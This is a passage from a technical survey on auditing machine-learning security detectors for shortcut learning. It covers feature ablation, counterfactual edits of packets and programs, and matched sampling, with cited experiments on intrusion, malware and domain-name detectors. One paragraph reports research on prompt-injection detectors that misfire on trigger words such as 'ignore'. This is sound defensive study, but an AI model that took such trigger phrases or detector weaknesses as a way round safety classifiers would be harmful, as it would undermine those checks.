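Another approach explains a model through concepts an engineer would recognise, rather than low-level features. *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this and reports fidelity of 93–99% on video streaming, congestion control and denial-of-service detection. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, object that Agua assumes its predefined concepts cover all of the model's reasoning and offers no way to check this. That could be a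 serious problem when looking for shortcuts, because a list of sensible networking concepts is unlikely to include a missing Ethernet header.

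## Removing suspect features and retraining

Attributions and surrogate trees identify suspect features. An auditor can test a suspect feature by ablation, which means removing it and measuring how far the detector's performance falls. Removing the feature only from the test data shows how much the trained detector relies on it. Removing it from all the data and training a new detector shows how much harder it is to separate the classes without it.

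### The same code removed in two ways

Arp and colleagues ran both experiments on a related task, recognising programmers by their source code. They used 1,632 C++ files, which were solutions to the same eight problems by 204 contestants in the 2017 Google Code Jam, a programming competition. Most contestants saved time by pasting a personal template into every solution, including code that the solution never used. The template identifies its author within the competition, but it would often be missing from other code by the same person.

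The researchers wrote a tool that deletes unused code and tried it on two published attribution methods. Deleting the code from the test files alone lowered the accuracy of both methods by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained, accuracy was only 6% below the original for one method and 7% for the other.

So the trained models relied heavily on the templates but could have learned to identify authors without them. Someone who ran only the retraining experiment would have concluded that the templates hardly mattered, while running only the other experiment would have suggested that the rest of the code contains little evidence of who wrote it.

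The 48% may overstate the model's reliance on templates, because test files without them look unlike anything in the training data, and that alone could cause errors. The small loss after retraining doesn't rule out reliance on them either, because the tool leaves in any template code that a solution uses.

### What to remove, and what to put in its place

Suppose a build tool leaves three traces in every malicious file and none in the benign ones, and a detector flags a file if it finds at least two of them. Removing any one trace from the test files doesn't change the results, even if the detector is retrained without it. An auditor who tests the traces one at a time would wrongly conclude that the detector doesn't rely on any of them. Removing all three together would expose the shortcut, so features that share an origin should be removed as a group.

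If the detector isn't retrained, the replacement value also matters. When an auditor sets every TTL to 0, a value absent from the training data, the score may fall only because the input is unfamiliar. Shuffling the TTLs among the test samples keeps the values realistic, though it can produce combinations that no real machine sends. *Bias in the Shadows* tried both zeros and random values on encrypted traffic, and accuracy fell by different amounts. Retraining avoids this problem because a column with the same value in every sample can't help the new detector.

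### nPrintML and the TTL bits

The best-known use of repeated removal in intrusion detection is on nPrintML, a published detector that doesn't use hand-designed features. It turns every bit of a packet's headers into a feature with the value 0 or 1, or −1 if the packet doesn't have that bit. It reads 896 bits from each of the first five packets of a flow, for a total of 4,480 features, and an automated tool chooses the model.

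Jacobs and colleagues reproduced its F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017, whose flow and labelling errors were described earlier, and used Trustee to approximate the model with a decision tree. The top of the tree tested bits of the TTL, which had also distinguished attacks from normal traffic in the 1999 DARPA data. The attacking machines were outside the monitored network, while those producing benign traffic were inside it. Most attacks came from a computer running Kali Linux, which starts the TTL at 64, but the distributed denial-of-service attacks came from Windows 8.1, which starts it at 128.

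Binary arithmetic probably explains why so few bits were enough. The number 64 is 01000000 and 128 is 10000000. (The paper puts the 1 one place too far to the right in both.) One router lowers these values to 63 (00111111) and 127 (01111111). The third bit is 0 in a packet that has crossed no router and 1 in a packet that has crossed a few. The second bit then separates Windows from Linux among the packets from outside. Jacobs and colleagues report that these two bits were enough to separate all the distributed denial-of-service attacks.

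They then set the TTL bits and other prominent features to −1 throughout the data and retrained the model, repeating this until only the TCP option bits were left. TCP options are settings that two machines exchange, mostly when they open a connection, such as the largest segment each will accept. With only these bits, the model still had an F1 of 0.990.

The options a machine sends depend largely on its operating system, so they may well have identified the same computers as the TTL did. They also indicate whether a flow has a second packet, because all the option bits for that packet are −1 if it is missing. The tree for the full model recognised port scans this way, and Jacobs and colleagues found that most port scans in the nPrint data did consist of a single packet.

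To test the original model elsewhere, they recorded about 12 hours of traffic on their university's network and labelled it with Suricata, a rule-based intrusion detection system. They took 1,344 flows that Suricata had flagged as denial of service, a random 1,366 of the 9 million port-scan flows, and 1,337 flows that had raised no alert.

| Measure | Benign | Denial of service | Port scan | Average |
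|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.653 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.256 |
| Recall | 0.806 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.315 |
| F1 | 0.722 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.282 |

The model did not identify any denial-of-service flows as denial of service. Most campus port scans contained a second packet, a reset that the scanner sends to avoid triggering the target's flood protection, so the rule about the missing packet failed on them.

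These figures are a little less damning than they look, because the model detected attacks better than it classified them. They imply that it called about 1,650 flows benign, of which about 570 were attacks. It therefore gave some attack label to about 79% of the attack flows, but also to 19% of the benign ones, which is too many for any network operator to use it. More than 1,100 of the denial-of-service flows must have been labeled as port scans. (The paper's text says the model called most of the traffic benign and only a few flows port scans, which doesn't fit the precision and recall it reports.)

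The labels are also limited, since "benign" here means only that Suricata raised no alert. Jacobs and colleagues tested the model trained on all the features, not the one trained on TCP options alone. The campus result is good evidence against the published model, but it does not show what the 0.990 was based on.

### What an unchanged score means

A detector's score can survive the removal of its most important features even when the detector relies on genuine signals, because those signals can be redundant. A flood of requests, for example, raises the number of packets and bytes and shortens the gaps between packets, so removing any one of these features would barely lower a sound detector's score. A surviving score is therefore weaker evidence of spurious correlations than Jacobs and colleagues suggest. They treat it as a strong indication, which an analysis of the features can then confirm.

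An unchanged score therefore shows that the label can be predicted from several different sets of features, but it doesn't show whether any of them are good ones to rely on. The nPrintML case is persuasive because the features that survived included TCP options. A denial-of-service attack doesn't depend on a particular set of TCP options, and an attacker could change them without weakening the attack.

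Scoring every retrained version on data that somebody else collected can also separate the two explanations. The score should stay largely the same if the remaining features reflect the attacks, but drop sharply if they reflect the testbed. Atif and Ali (2026) ran this test in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, using XGBoost and two datasets, UNSW-NB15 and the 2018 successor to CIC-IDS-2017, both converted to the same list of flow features. They drew equal numbers of benign and attack flows from each dataset and dropped the ports at the start. They then looked for single features that predicted the label with an F1 above 0.90, sorted these features into three groups and removed the groups one after another.

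| Features removed | Features left | F1, same dataset | F1, other dataset | Attacks missed, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 36 | 0.9972 | 0.0488 | 96.6% |
| TTL and packet lengths | 32 | 0.9972 | 0.0282 | 98.5% |
| TTL, packet lengths, server's TCP flags and maximum window sizes | 29 | 0.9966 | 0.8116 | 12.9% |

The three versions perform almost identically when tested on the dataset they were trained on. On the other dataset, two of them miss nearly every attack and the third finds most of them. The jump from 0.03 to 0.81 must come from the features, because all three versions faced the same change in attack types. A low score in the last columns could by itself mean that the detector had learned real attacks of the wrong kind, since the two datasets contain almost entirely different types of attack.

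Atif and Ali's experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that the leak was spread across many features, because they removed the feature groups in only one order. The flags and window sizes, which they removed last, may have caused the whole failure, and a run that removed only those would show whether they did. They also chose the final feature set by its score on the second dataset, so that score, 0.81, is probably optimistic. On balanced data, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67, and the published figures imply that their detector flagged more than a quarter of the benign flows.

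### Training on the suspects alone

The reverse ablation keeps only the suspected feature. This avoids the problem of the three build traces, because a redundant shortcut still works when it is the only feature left. D'hooge and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with the destination port and repeated it with the other metadata in their ten datasets. Source addresses alone often gave perfect models. Destination addresses alone gave accuracies from 60% to more than 99%, and timestamps alone gave about 70% on UNSW-NB15 and at least 85% on the other datasets.

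The source port also reached 60% to more than 90%, even though the operating system picks it more or less arbitrarily. Different systems pick from different ranges. One of the researchers' Linux machines used ports 32768 to 60999, while a Windows machine used 1025 to 65535. If a dataset's makers attack from one system and defend with another, the port can reveal which machine is which.

D'hooge and colleagues list 29 published articles whose models had kept at least one of these metadata features or something derived from it. In some of these studies, researchers had tried to remove the metadata by deleting the addresses, but they kept features they had computed by grouping flows by address, so the information stayed in the data.

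A dataset's makers can cause the same problem. NSL-KDD has no destination port column, but its "service" column contains much the same information. A random forest trained on that column alone was 90% accurate on a random split of balanced data and 75% accurate on the supplied test set, which contains new attacks. Before trusting an ablation, an auditor should therefore check whether the remaining columns can predict the removed one.

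### Taking features away and adding them back

The September 2026 audit in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* tests both the removal of suspect features and its opposite. CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, the dataset, has 3.6 million flows, including 741,907 attack flows, and 126 recordings of attack sessions. The auditors trained four model types on four feature sets. They kept each recording entirely in either the training or the test set, and repeated everything with three random splits. The scores below are macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for benign and attack traffic, in percent.

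| Features | Number | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, application and protocol fields, ports, host identifiers | 75 | 88.36 | 89.11 | 88.66 | 89.86 |
| The same without host identifiers | 69 | 88.07 | 89.09 | 88.65 | 89.33 |
| Behaviour only | 55 | 92.58 | 92.59 | 92.55 | 90.62 |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 61 | 99.28 | 97.37 | 84.07 | 90.62 |

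The six host identifiers are the network addresses, hardware addresses and manufacturer codes of the two machines. Removing them and retraining made almost no difference, even though a single machine had sent nearly all the attacks outside one category. Either the original models had not been using the identifiers, or the retrained models used other fields instead. Retraining alone can't show which explanation is right. Blanking the identifiers in the original models' test data could have shown this, but the auditors didn't do that.

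Removing the ports and the application and protocol fields as well raised the score of every model. The auditors take this as a sign that those fields had made the models rely on details of the testbed. That is plausible, but the boosted trees gained about four points, and the scores in the first three rows have standard deviations of six to eight points across the three divisions. With a conventional random split of the flows, the same removal raised the boosted trees' score only from 87.99 to 88.65, so an ablation on a random split would have shown little of the effect.

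The last row shows results with one artifact, the timestamps, restored. They helped the trees most with ARP spoofing, an attack that diverts local traffic through the attacker's machine. The boosted trees detected 36% of it from behaviour alone and 99.5% with timestamps. With timestamps, the random forest reached only 48% and the linear model stayed at 35%. A tree can isolate the hours in which an attack took place, whereas a linear model can only give more weight to later or earlier times. Holding out whole recordings did not prevent this, because the dataset's makers had recorded each type of attack in its own period, so a held-out recording falls in the same period as the others of its type.

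Removing features stopped three of the models from detecting one attack, DNS beaconing, in which an infected machine hides messages to its controller in ordinary-looking domain lookups. These models found 27.8% of the beaconing flows with all 75 features and none with the 55 behavioural ones. The auditors attribute the drop to the loss of the attacker's address, which they say the models had memorised. But the smaller set lacked 20 features, including the ports and the application fields, and the audit doesn't report recall on this attack for the version that lacked only the identifiers. It does seem clear that a single flow's statistics can't expose a beacon that looks like any other lookup.

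### When removal is expensive

Some detectors perform much worse when retrained without suspect features. *False Sense of Security* (Drichel and Meyer, 2023) examined detectors of machine-generated domain names. Much malware computes a long list of domain names and looks them up in turn until it finds one its operator has registered. Most of these lookups fail, so a detector can search a network's failed lookups for machine-generated names. The leading neural network correctly classified 99.9% of names in data that combined malicious names from 106 generating algorithms with benign failed lookups from a German university.

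Drichel and Meyer used attribution methods to find five differences between benign and malicious domain names in the training data that a detector should not rely on. No malicious name was longer than 59 characters. Benign names had seven dots on average, and malicious ones about one. Of the top-level domains (the part after the last dot), 274 occurred only in benign names and 115 only in malicious ones. Almost 8% of the benign names, but none of the malicious ones, were malformed and could never have worked. The prefix "www." was rare but occurred in 3,382 benign names and only 183 malicious ones. Adding it to malicious names that the detectors had caught made the detectors miss 74% of them.

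The researchers then cleaned the data and retrained. They kept only valid domain names, and only one for each registered name (the "example" in www.example.com). From the remaining names, they removed the ending (".com"), the subdomains in front ("www"), or both.

| What the detector reads | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full names, original data | 99.9% | 99.98% | 0.3% |
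| Full names, cleaned data | 96.9% | 98.1% | 4.2% |
| Cleaned data, no ending | 95.4% | 97.9% | 7.1% |
| Cleaned data, no subdomains | 93.1% | 93.7% | 7.6% |
| Cleaned data, registered name only | 89.1% | 88.8% | 10.5% |

The false-positive rate rose about seventeenfold before the researchers removed any features. Part of the rise occurred because the test became harder, since the original data contained many easy benign samples, such as malformed names and many variations on the university's own domain.

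The rest of the loss is real, and the detector lost some useful evidence. Drichel and Meyer accept that a domain name's ending is a valid signal in this data, but they remove it because an attacker can freely choose another. Once the detector could read only the registered name, it completely missed two of the generating algorithms. A drop in performance after retraining shows only that the removed features were informative, not that they were artifacts.

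Drichel and Meyer also tested the reduced detector on another network. They trained it on university data from late 2017, then tested it on failed lookups that Siemens recorded 17 months later and on names that 46 algorithms generated in that month. It detected 85.7% of the malicious names on average, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. That rate is far lower than the 10.5% in the table, presumably because real traffic repeats many easy names. But on about 311 million benign names, it could still mean about 1.6 million false alarms, more than the 1.2 million malicious names in the test. Drichel and Meyer don't report how the original detector performs on the same test, so the experiment shows that the reduced detector transfers reasonably well, but not that it does so because features were removed.

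They propose running both detectors side by side. If the detector without the suspect features flags a domain name and the full detector passes it, an attacker may be exploiting one of the shortcuts. If only the full detector flags it, the malware may belong to a family that can be recognized only by the name's ending or subdomains.

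## Editing the artifact or the behaviour, one at a time

In a counterfactual edit, the auditor takes a single sample, changes either the suspected artifact or the behaviour while keeping the other fixed, and checks whether the detector's output changes. This is narrower than ablation, which removes a feature from every sample at once. The auditor doesn't retrain the detector, so the result applies to the model that will be in use.

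### Filling the two empty cells

When an artifact separates the classes well, nearly every sample in a dataset is either malicious with the artifact or benign without it. A random split tests the detector on the same two kinds of sample. The counterfactual test adds malicious samples without the artifact and benign samples with it.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 malicious files that contain a string left by a build tool, and 1,000 benign files that don't. The auditor removes the string from copies of the malicious files, adds it to copies of the benign ones, and runs all 4,000 files through the detector. The numbers in this example are invented.

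| | String present | String absent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 960 flagged, 4% missed (original files) | 580 flagged, 42% missed (edited copies) |
| Benign | 310 flagged, 31% false alarms (edited copies) | 10 flagged, 1% false alarms (original files) |

The detector misses 4% of the original malware and falsely flags 1% of the original benign files. On the edited copies, these rates rise to 42% and 31%. Comparing the cells within a row gives the effect of the string. Removing it lowers the detection rate by 38 percentage points, and adding it raises the false alarm rate by 30 points. Comparing the cells within a column gives the effect of behaviour, which is 65 points with the string and 57 without. The detector therefore uses both, since the flagged counts differ within each row and within each column, and behaviour has the larger effect.

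The auditor needs both kinds of edited copy because a detector that relies on the string can still pass half of the test. A detector that flags a file only if it has the string and also behaves suspiciously would miss every malicious file without the string but raise no false alarms on benign files with it. A detector that flags a file for either sign would catch the malicious files without the string but raise false alarms on the benign files with it.

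The table also predicts that if the string never appears in use, the detector would catch 58% of malware, with the same false-positive rate as in the laboratory.

Some datasets already contain a few malicious files without the artifact and a few benign files with it. In the first worked example, 300 malicious files lacked the leftover string and 200 benign files had it. An auditor can score these files before editing any, although they may be unusual in other ways.

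An artifact can also mark the benign class, like the "www." prefix that made domain-name detectors miss malicious names. In 2019, researchers reported that a commercial antivirus model gave too much weight to strings from a benign program.

### What makes an edit valid

Jacobs and colleagues recommend care when altering existing data, so that the results are realistic inputs that the model ought to handle. For a program, this means that the edited file still runs and does what it did before. Deleting a string from the middle of a Windows program shifts everything after it, so the code may look for its data in the wrong place. Overwriting the string with neutral text of the same length avoids the shift, but can still change what the program does if it uses the string. The auditor can check for such changes by running both versions in a sandbox and comparing their behaviour.

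Edited packets must still form a valid TCP connection. TCP numbers the bytes that each side sends, and the other side acknowledges them by number. If an auditor shifts one side's sequence numbers, the other side's acknowledgements must shift by the same amount. The auditor must also recalculate the checksums, which let a receiver detect damaged packets.

The random masking in *Bias in the Shadows* follows this principle for some fields. It gives the first packet random addresses and ports and keeps them for the rest of the session. It also randomises the first sequence number and timestamp but preserves the differences between packets. Other fields, including checksums, receive independent random values. A random 16-bit checksum is almost always wrong, and a real receiver would discard the packet, so the results for that field are weak evidence about the traffic a detector would process in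 practice.

The hardest requirement is to change nothing else. Altering almost any byte of a signed program invalidates its digital signature, which the detector may also read. In network traffic, adding a one-second delay changes a flow's duration, its average gap between packets and its packet rate. An auditor can find these side effects by recomputing all the features for the original and edited versions and listing those that differ.

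A control edit helps to separate the effect of the artifact from the effect of editing the file at all. Suppose that adding a meaningless string of the same length to the benign files in the invented example raised false alarms from 1% to 6%. Five points of the 30-point increase would then come from the editing, and the other 25 from the particular string.

To change the behaviour but keep the artifact, researchers usually have to make a new sample. They can compile a harmless program with the malware author's tools, or browse the web for an hour from the testbed machine that launched the attacks. They must then confirm that the new sample is harmless, because otherwise a correct detection could be counted as a false alarm.

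### The Heartbleed flows

Jacobs and colleagues made new Heartbleed attack samples to test a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017. Heartbleed exploits a flaw in how some servers handle TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. TLS lets one machine send a short "heartbeat" message and state its length, and the other machine sends the same content back. Vulnerable servers didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever was next to the message in the server's memory.

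The forest used 78 flow statistics and correctly classified every Heartbleed flow in the test data, but there were only three. A detector that recognised 40% of such flows would still get all three right about 6% of the time. Balancing the classes had only added copies of the same few training attacks.

The surrogate tree separated the Heartbleed flows by testing only whether the largest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes. When the researchers removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well. In the recordings, they found that the attack tool had never closed its connections between heartbeat messages, which they say produced the high values of both features.

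They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed each connection once the server returned the leaked data. The largest packets stayed about the same size, but the total time between the server's packets became much shorter. The forest identified none of the new attacks as Heartbleed.

This result also counts against the surrogate tree, which had a fidelity of 0.99 on the original data. The new attacks still had large packets, so the tree's first test would have caught them. The forest must have needed something else, probably timing. The edit revealed a difference between the detector and its copy that the original data could not, as in the VPN case, where overwriting the three bytes in the tree changed nothing.

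Jacobs and colleagues list the forest's case as a failure on out-of-distribution samples, meaning samples unlike the training data, because it had seen too few kinds of attack. They reserve "shortcut learning" for the VPN classifier. A good argument for their choice is that some real attackers hold a connection open and read the server's memory repeatedly, so a long connection is part of one version of the attack. A detector that had learned that version perfectly could still miss another.

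The long connection is arguably a shortcut, because the server leaks its memory whether or not the connection stays open. The connections stayed open because of how somebody ran a tool in a testbed, which makes their length an artifact. A rule that relies on connection length fails as soon as an attacker closes the connection.

The experiment doesn't settle the question because it fills only one of the two missing cells. The other would contain harmless connections that stay open for as long and carry equally large replies. If the forest labelled those as Heartbleed, it would be treating the open connection as the attack. If it labelled them benign, it would have learned a narrower pattern that at least excludes ordinary traffic. A connection that stays open and exchanges heartbeats with correct lengths, so that the server leaks nothing, would also be a useful sample.

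More varied attacks would help repair the detector in both cases, but one that has learned the shortcut also needs benign examples of long connections.

Jacobs and colleagues do not report repeating the attack on their own machines with the connections left open as a control, so some of the failure could come from differences between their network and the original testbed. The 1,000 attacks also all follow one script, which makes them closer to one new variant than to 1,000 independent tests. They are still strong evidence that a perfect score on three flows did not measure how well the detector recognises Heartbleed in general. The slowed Mirai traffic that lowered Kitsune's anomaly scores was a similar edit, and it also tested only malicious traffic.

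### Identifiers in encrypted traffic

Researchers have made the most extensive edits of this kind on classifiers that identify the website or app behind an encrypted connection. These classifiers use the same packet fields as attack detectors, although most of them do not detect attacks.

In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) examined ET-BERT, a pre-trained network modelled on the language model BERT, on the task of identifying which of 120 websites a single packet came from. Each side of a TCP connection picks a random starting sequence number and counts upwards, so packets from the same connection have similar values. Together, the sequence and acknowledgement numbers almost uniquely identify the connection, and TCP timestamps make it easier still to identify. If a random split puts packets from one connection in both the training and test sets, the model can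 match a test packet to its connection and repeat the label it learned for that connection in training.

| How the researchers split the data | Sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| By packet | Unchanged | 97.4% |
| By packet | Randomised in the test data only | 19.5% |
| By packet | Removed from training and test data | 52.2% |
| By flow | Unchanged | 28.0% |

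The second row is the counterfactual edit, which is fairly clean. Connections start at random numbers anyway, and the model reads each packet alone, so mismatches between neighbouring packets cannot affect its output. The loss of 78 percentage points shows that the trained model depended on these fields. Retraining without them recovered some of the accuracy, as it did for the programmers' templates described earlier.

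Splitting by flow keeps all the packets of a connection on the same side of the split. The accuracy of 28.0% with this split suggests that the retrained model in the third row was still using other traces of individual connections. However, Zhao and colleagues also used a balanced and much smaller training set for the flow split, which may explain part of the gap.

Splitting training and test data by flow doesn't remove artifacts that whole recordings share. Zhao and colleagues used this split to test five published models on telling malware traffic from benign traffic, and all five scored at least 97.6%. The malware had run in controlled environments. The researchers set the task aside as very simple, without editing it, so the scores could mean either that the malware was easy to recognize or that the testbed was.

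*SoK* reports 348 experiments on ET-BERT and a second pre-trained model, YaTC, with ten classes from each of two recent datasets. The researchers retrained the model after every change, so their results are weaker evidence of what the original model used.

| Fields randomised | ET-BERT accuracy, before and after | YaTC accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware addresses, network addresses and ports | 0.96, 0.51 | 0.90, 0.62 |
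| Also packet identifiers, IP checksums, sequence and acknowledgement numbers | 0.63, 0.57 | 0.60, 0.55 |
| Instead of those, window sizes and TCP options such as timestamps | 0.63, 0.57 | 0.60, 0.56 |
| All of the above and server names, in each model's original set-up | 0.91, 0.59 | 0.93, 0.68 |

The first three rows are averages over different ways of cutting traffic into inputs. For the second and third rows, the addresses and ports are already random in the "before" figure, and the averages cover only designs where one connection can supply both training and test samples.

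The averages combine very different results from the two datasets. After the researchers randomised addresses and ports, ET-BERT's mean accuracy was about 0.70 on one dataset and 0.33 on the other, where several designs did no better than guessing (0.10). Sequence numbers also seem to matter far less here than they did for Zhao and colleagues' model, and retraining is one likely reason.

The same study used edits to test the claim that models can find patterns in encrypted content. The researchers gave each model only the encrypted bytes, then replaced them with random bytes of the same length, and then with one repeated value, which leaves only the length. ET-BERT scored close to chance in all three cases. YaTC averaged about 0.30 with the real bytes, 0.30 with random ones and 0.40 with the repeated value. The encrypted content therefore gave YaTC no useful information beyond its length,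 and the apparent randomness made the length harder to use.

Two models can also respond differently to the same edit on the same data, so an auditor can't assume that a field which misled one detector matters to another. *Bias in the Shadows* replaced the sequence and acknowledgement numbers in Surfshark VPN traffic with zeros, random values or differences between packets. NetMamba's accuracy fell from 96.2% to between 85.3% and 87.0%, while the decision tree lost at most 1.4 points.

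### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

Prompt injection is text that tries to override a language model's instructions, and some detectors of it react to single words. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, used a language model to write 339 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". The detector ProtectAIv2 correctly passed 86% of ordinary harmless prompts but only 57% of these. PromptGuard passed fewer than 1% of them, but it also passed only 27% of the ordinary ones, so trigger words can't explain most of its errors. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, inserted a trigger word into harmless prompts and, as a control, a neutral technical term of similar length into the same prompts. In language models trained to refuse attacks, one trigger word raised false refusals by up to 50%, and the neutral term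 had no such effect. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that two newer safety models had no false positives on Li and Liu's prompts, though the rate for a third, Granite, rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. Success on purpose-written prompts may not carry over to real ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 still flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks almost eliminated the errors on prompts written for the test, but left many of those on the public ones.

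## Matching the source and date of benign and malicious samples

Editing samples works when an artifact is in a few known places, such as a string or a header field. But an app's store and age can leave traces throughout its code, too many to edit one by one. In matched sampling, the auditor instead redraws the benign and malicious samples so that both come from the same stores and dates, retrains the detector and compares the scores.

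### How to match two classes

A hypothetical dataset has 10,000 benign and 1,000 malicious apps from two sources. The matched version keeps as many apps as possible with ten benign apps for every malicious one in each source.

| | Benign | Malicious | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play, original | 9,000 | 300 | 3% |
| Chinese stores, original | 1,000 | 700 | 41% |
| Google Play, matched | 3,000 | 300 | 9% |
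| Chinese stores, matched | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |

In the original data, an app from a Chinese store is about 13 times as likely to be malicious as one from Google Play. After matching, the store alone gives no information about the class. To match on date as well, the auditor uses the same ratio of malicious to benign apps within each store and month.

The score can fall after matching even if the detector had not used the store, because the matched dataset is 60% smaller and its malware may be harder to recognise. To control for size, the auditor can train a second detector on 4,400 apps drawn at random from the original dataset, then test both detectors on the same matched apps. If the second detector does clearly worse, it probably learned something about the stores that doesn't help on matched apps.

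### Malware from Chinese stores and from Google Play

Most apps in the AndroZoo archive come from Google Play, but most of its apps that many antivirus engines flag come from Chinese stores. Arp and colleagues measured how much this difference can inflate a detector's score. They combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores, Anzhi and AppChina. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google Play. In both datasets, at least ten antivirus engines had flagged each malicious app.

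They trained on each dataset a linear support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each feature. The features came from two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS. DREBIN's features include permissions, components, function calls and network addresses, while OPSEQS uses sequences of bytecode instructions.

| Measure | DREBIN, Chinese malware | DREBIN, Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese malware | OPSEQS, Play malware |
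|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| F1 | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.722 |

When both classes came from Google Play, DREBIN missed about 154 of every 1,000 malicious apps instead of 36, and OPSEQS missed 266 instead of 117. Accuracy barely changed because most of the apps are benign. A model that labeled every app benign would have an accuracy of 0.909.

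Deleting the address play.google.com, which DREBIN used as a sign of a benign app, would not have solved the problem, because OPSEQS doesn't use addresses and its recall fell further than DREBIN's.

Malware on Google Play has got past Google's checks, so it may look more like ordinary software than malware from other stores does, and this may also account for some of the drop. Arp and colleagues deliberately ignored the apps' dates, so even the lower scores are probably too high.

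### Swapping the stores

In *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues report a larger experiment that includes a more direct test. They collected 15,000 benign and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same numbers from other sources in AndroZoo. They trained five detectors on 20,000 apps, half of them malicious, and tested them on 5,000 apps, 500 of them malicious. The table gives the F1 scores of three detectors, averaged over three draws. MalScan uses the graph of calls between functions, and HCC is a neural network that also learns from the names of malware families.

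| Training apps | Test apps | DREBIN | MalScan | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes from Play | Both classes from Play | 0.776 | 0.841 | 0.813 |
| Both classes from other sources | Both classes from other sources | 0.658 | 0.614 | 0.782 |
| Benign from Play, malware from other sources | Benign from Play, malware from other sources | 0.899 | 0.814 | 0.936 |
| Benign from Play, malware from other sources | Malware from Play, benign from other sources | 0.082 | 0.080 | 0.076 |
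| Both classes from Play | Both classes from other sources | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.261 |

When the researchers swapped the sources, all five detectors had F1 scores below 0.09, which is worse than the 0.18 from flagging every test app. Changing the store without a swap also lowered the scores, as the last row shows, but they stayed above 0.18. The larger drop after the swap is good evidence that the detectors had learned to tell the stores apart.

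An auditor should run the swap as well as the matched comparison, because matching alone can miss a shortcut, as it would have with MalScan. MalScan's F1 was 0.814 with mismatched sources and 0.841 with both classes from Google Play, but its score after the swap was 0.080.

The last row also shows that a detector trained on matched data may not work on apps from another store. Chow and colleagues recommend using the same mix of stores for both classes and reporting a separate score for each store. When they trained DREBIN on a mix in which 80% of the apps came from Google Play, its F1 was 0.712 on the whole mix, but 0.774 on Play apps and 0.573 on the others.

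Mismatched sources are common in published datasets. More than half of the 42 Android datasets that Chow and colleagues surveyed mixed sources. In APIGraph, which covers 2012 to 2018, nearly all the benign apps were available on Google Play, compared with 10% of the malware. About 82% of the malware was in VirusShare, a collection of malware samples.

### How an app reveals its year

Google numbers each version of Android's programming interface, calling the number the API level, and raises the number when it adds or withdraws functions. An app can't have been written to use a function that didn't exist yet, and developers gradually stop using functions that Google has withdrawn. The list of functions and permissions in an app therefore roughly indicates its age.

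Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, give several examples. The permission to read external storage dates from 2012, and com.google.android.gms.ads.adactivity, a component for showing Google's adverts, dates from 2013. Google withdrew an older way of sending web requests in 2015, and in 2017 it discouraged developers from using getDeviceId, a function that returns a phone's unique number.

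These features reveal the class if the malware is older than the benign apps. That often happens because researchers rarely update malware collections after releasing them, while anyone can download current benign apps from a store. Liu and colleagues list six studies that combined malware from 2017 or earlier with benign apps from 2016 or later and reported accuracy or F1 of at least 96%. One of the six, by Fan and colleagues, compared explanation methods on Android malware, so some of the detectors it explained may have relied on dates.

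### The date experiment

To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues took 3,000 malicious apps for each year from 2010 to 2020, and a larger pool of benign apps from the same years, from AndroZoo. They trained DREBIN on five selections with equal numbers of benign and malicious apps and scored it by tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part in turn.

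| Malware from | Benign apps from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% |

Mismatched dates reduced the error rate from 5–7% to less than 1%. The last four selections all contain 18,000 apps, so dataset size can't explain the difference.

The researchers then tested each of the two mismatched detectors on the selection with the opposite dates. The detector trained on newer malware was right 9.7% of the time and the one trained on older malware 14.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Based on the published precision and recall, the first detector found 3.5% of the malware and flagged about 84% of the benign apps, so it had mostly learned to flag new apps.

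Feature weights support this. The advert component counted towards "benign" when the benign apps were newer and towards "malicious" when the malware was newer. The function getDeviceId was a leading sign of malware only when the malware was older. An analyst could easily find this link plausible, since spyware does collect phone numbers and identifiers, and earlier studies had also reported the function as an important sign of malware.

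Deleting a list of dated features would not be enough. Four other models that used only 154 permissions and function calls still reached at least 98% accuracy with older malware and newer benign apps. Liu and colleagues also found that many of DREBIN's top features correlated with the apps' age even though they weren't on the official lists of additions and withdrawals. When they paired malware from 2010 with benign apps from progressively later years, scores tended to rise.

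### Training on future data is a different error

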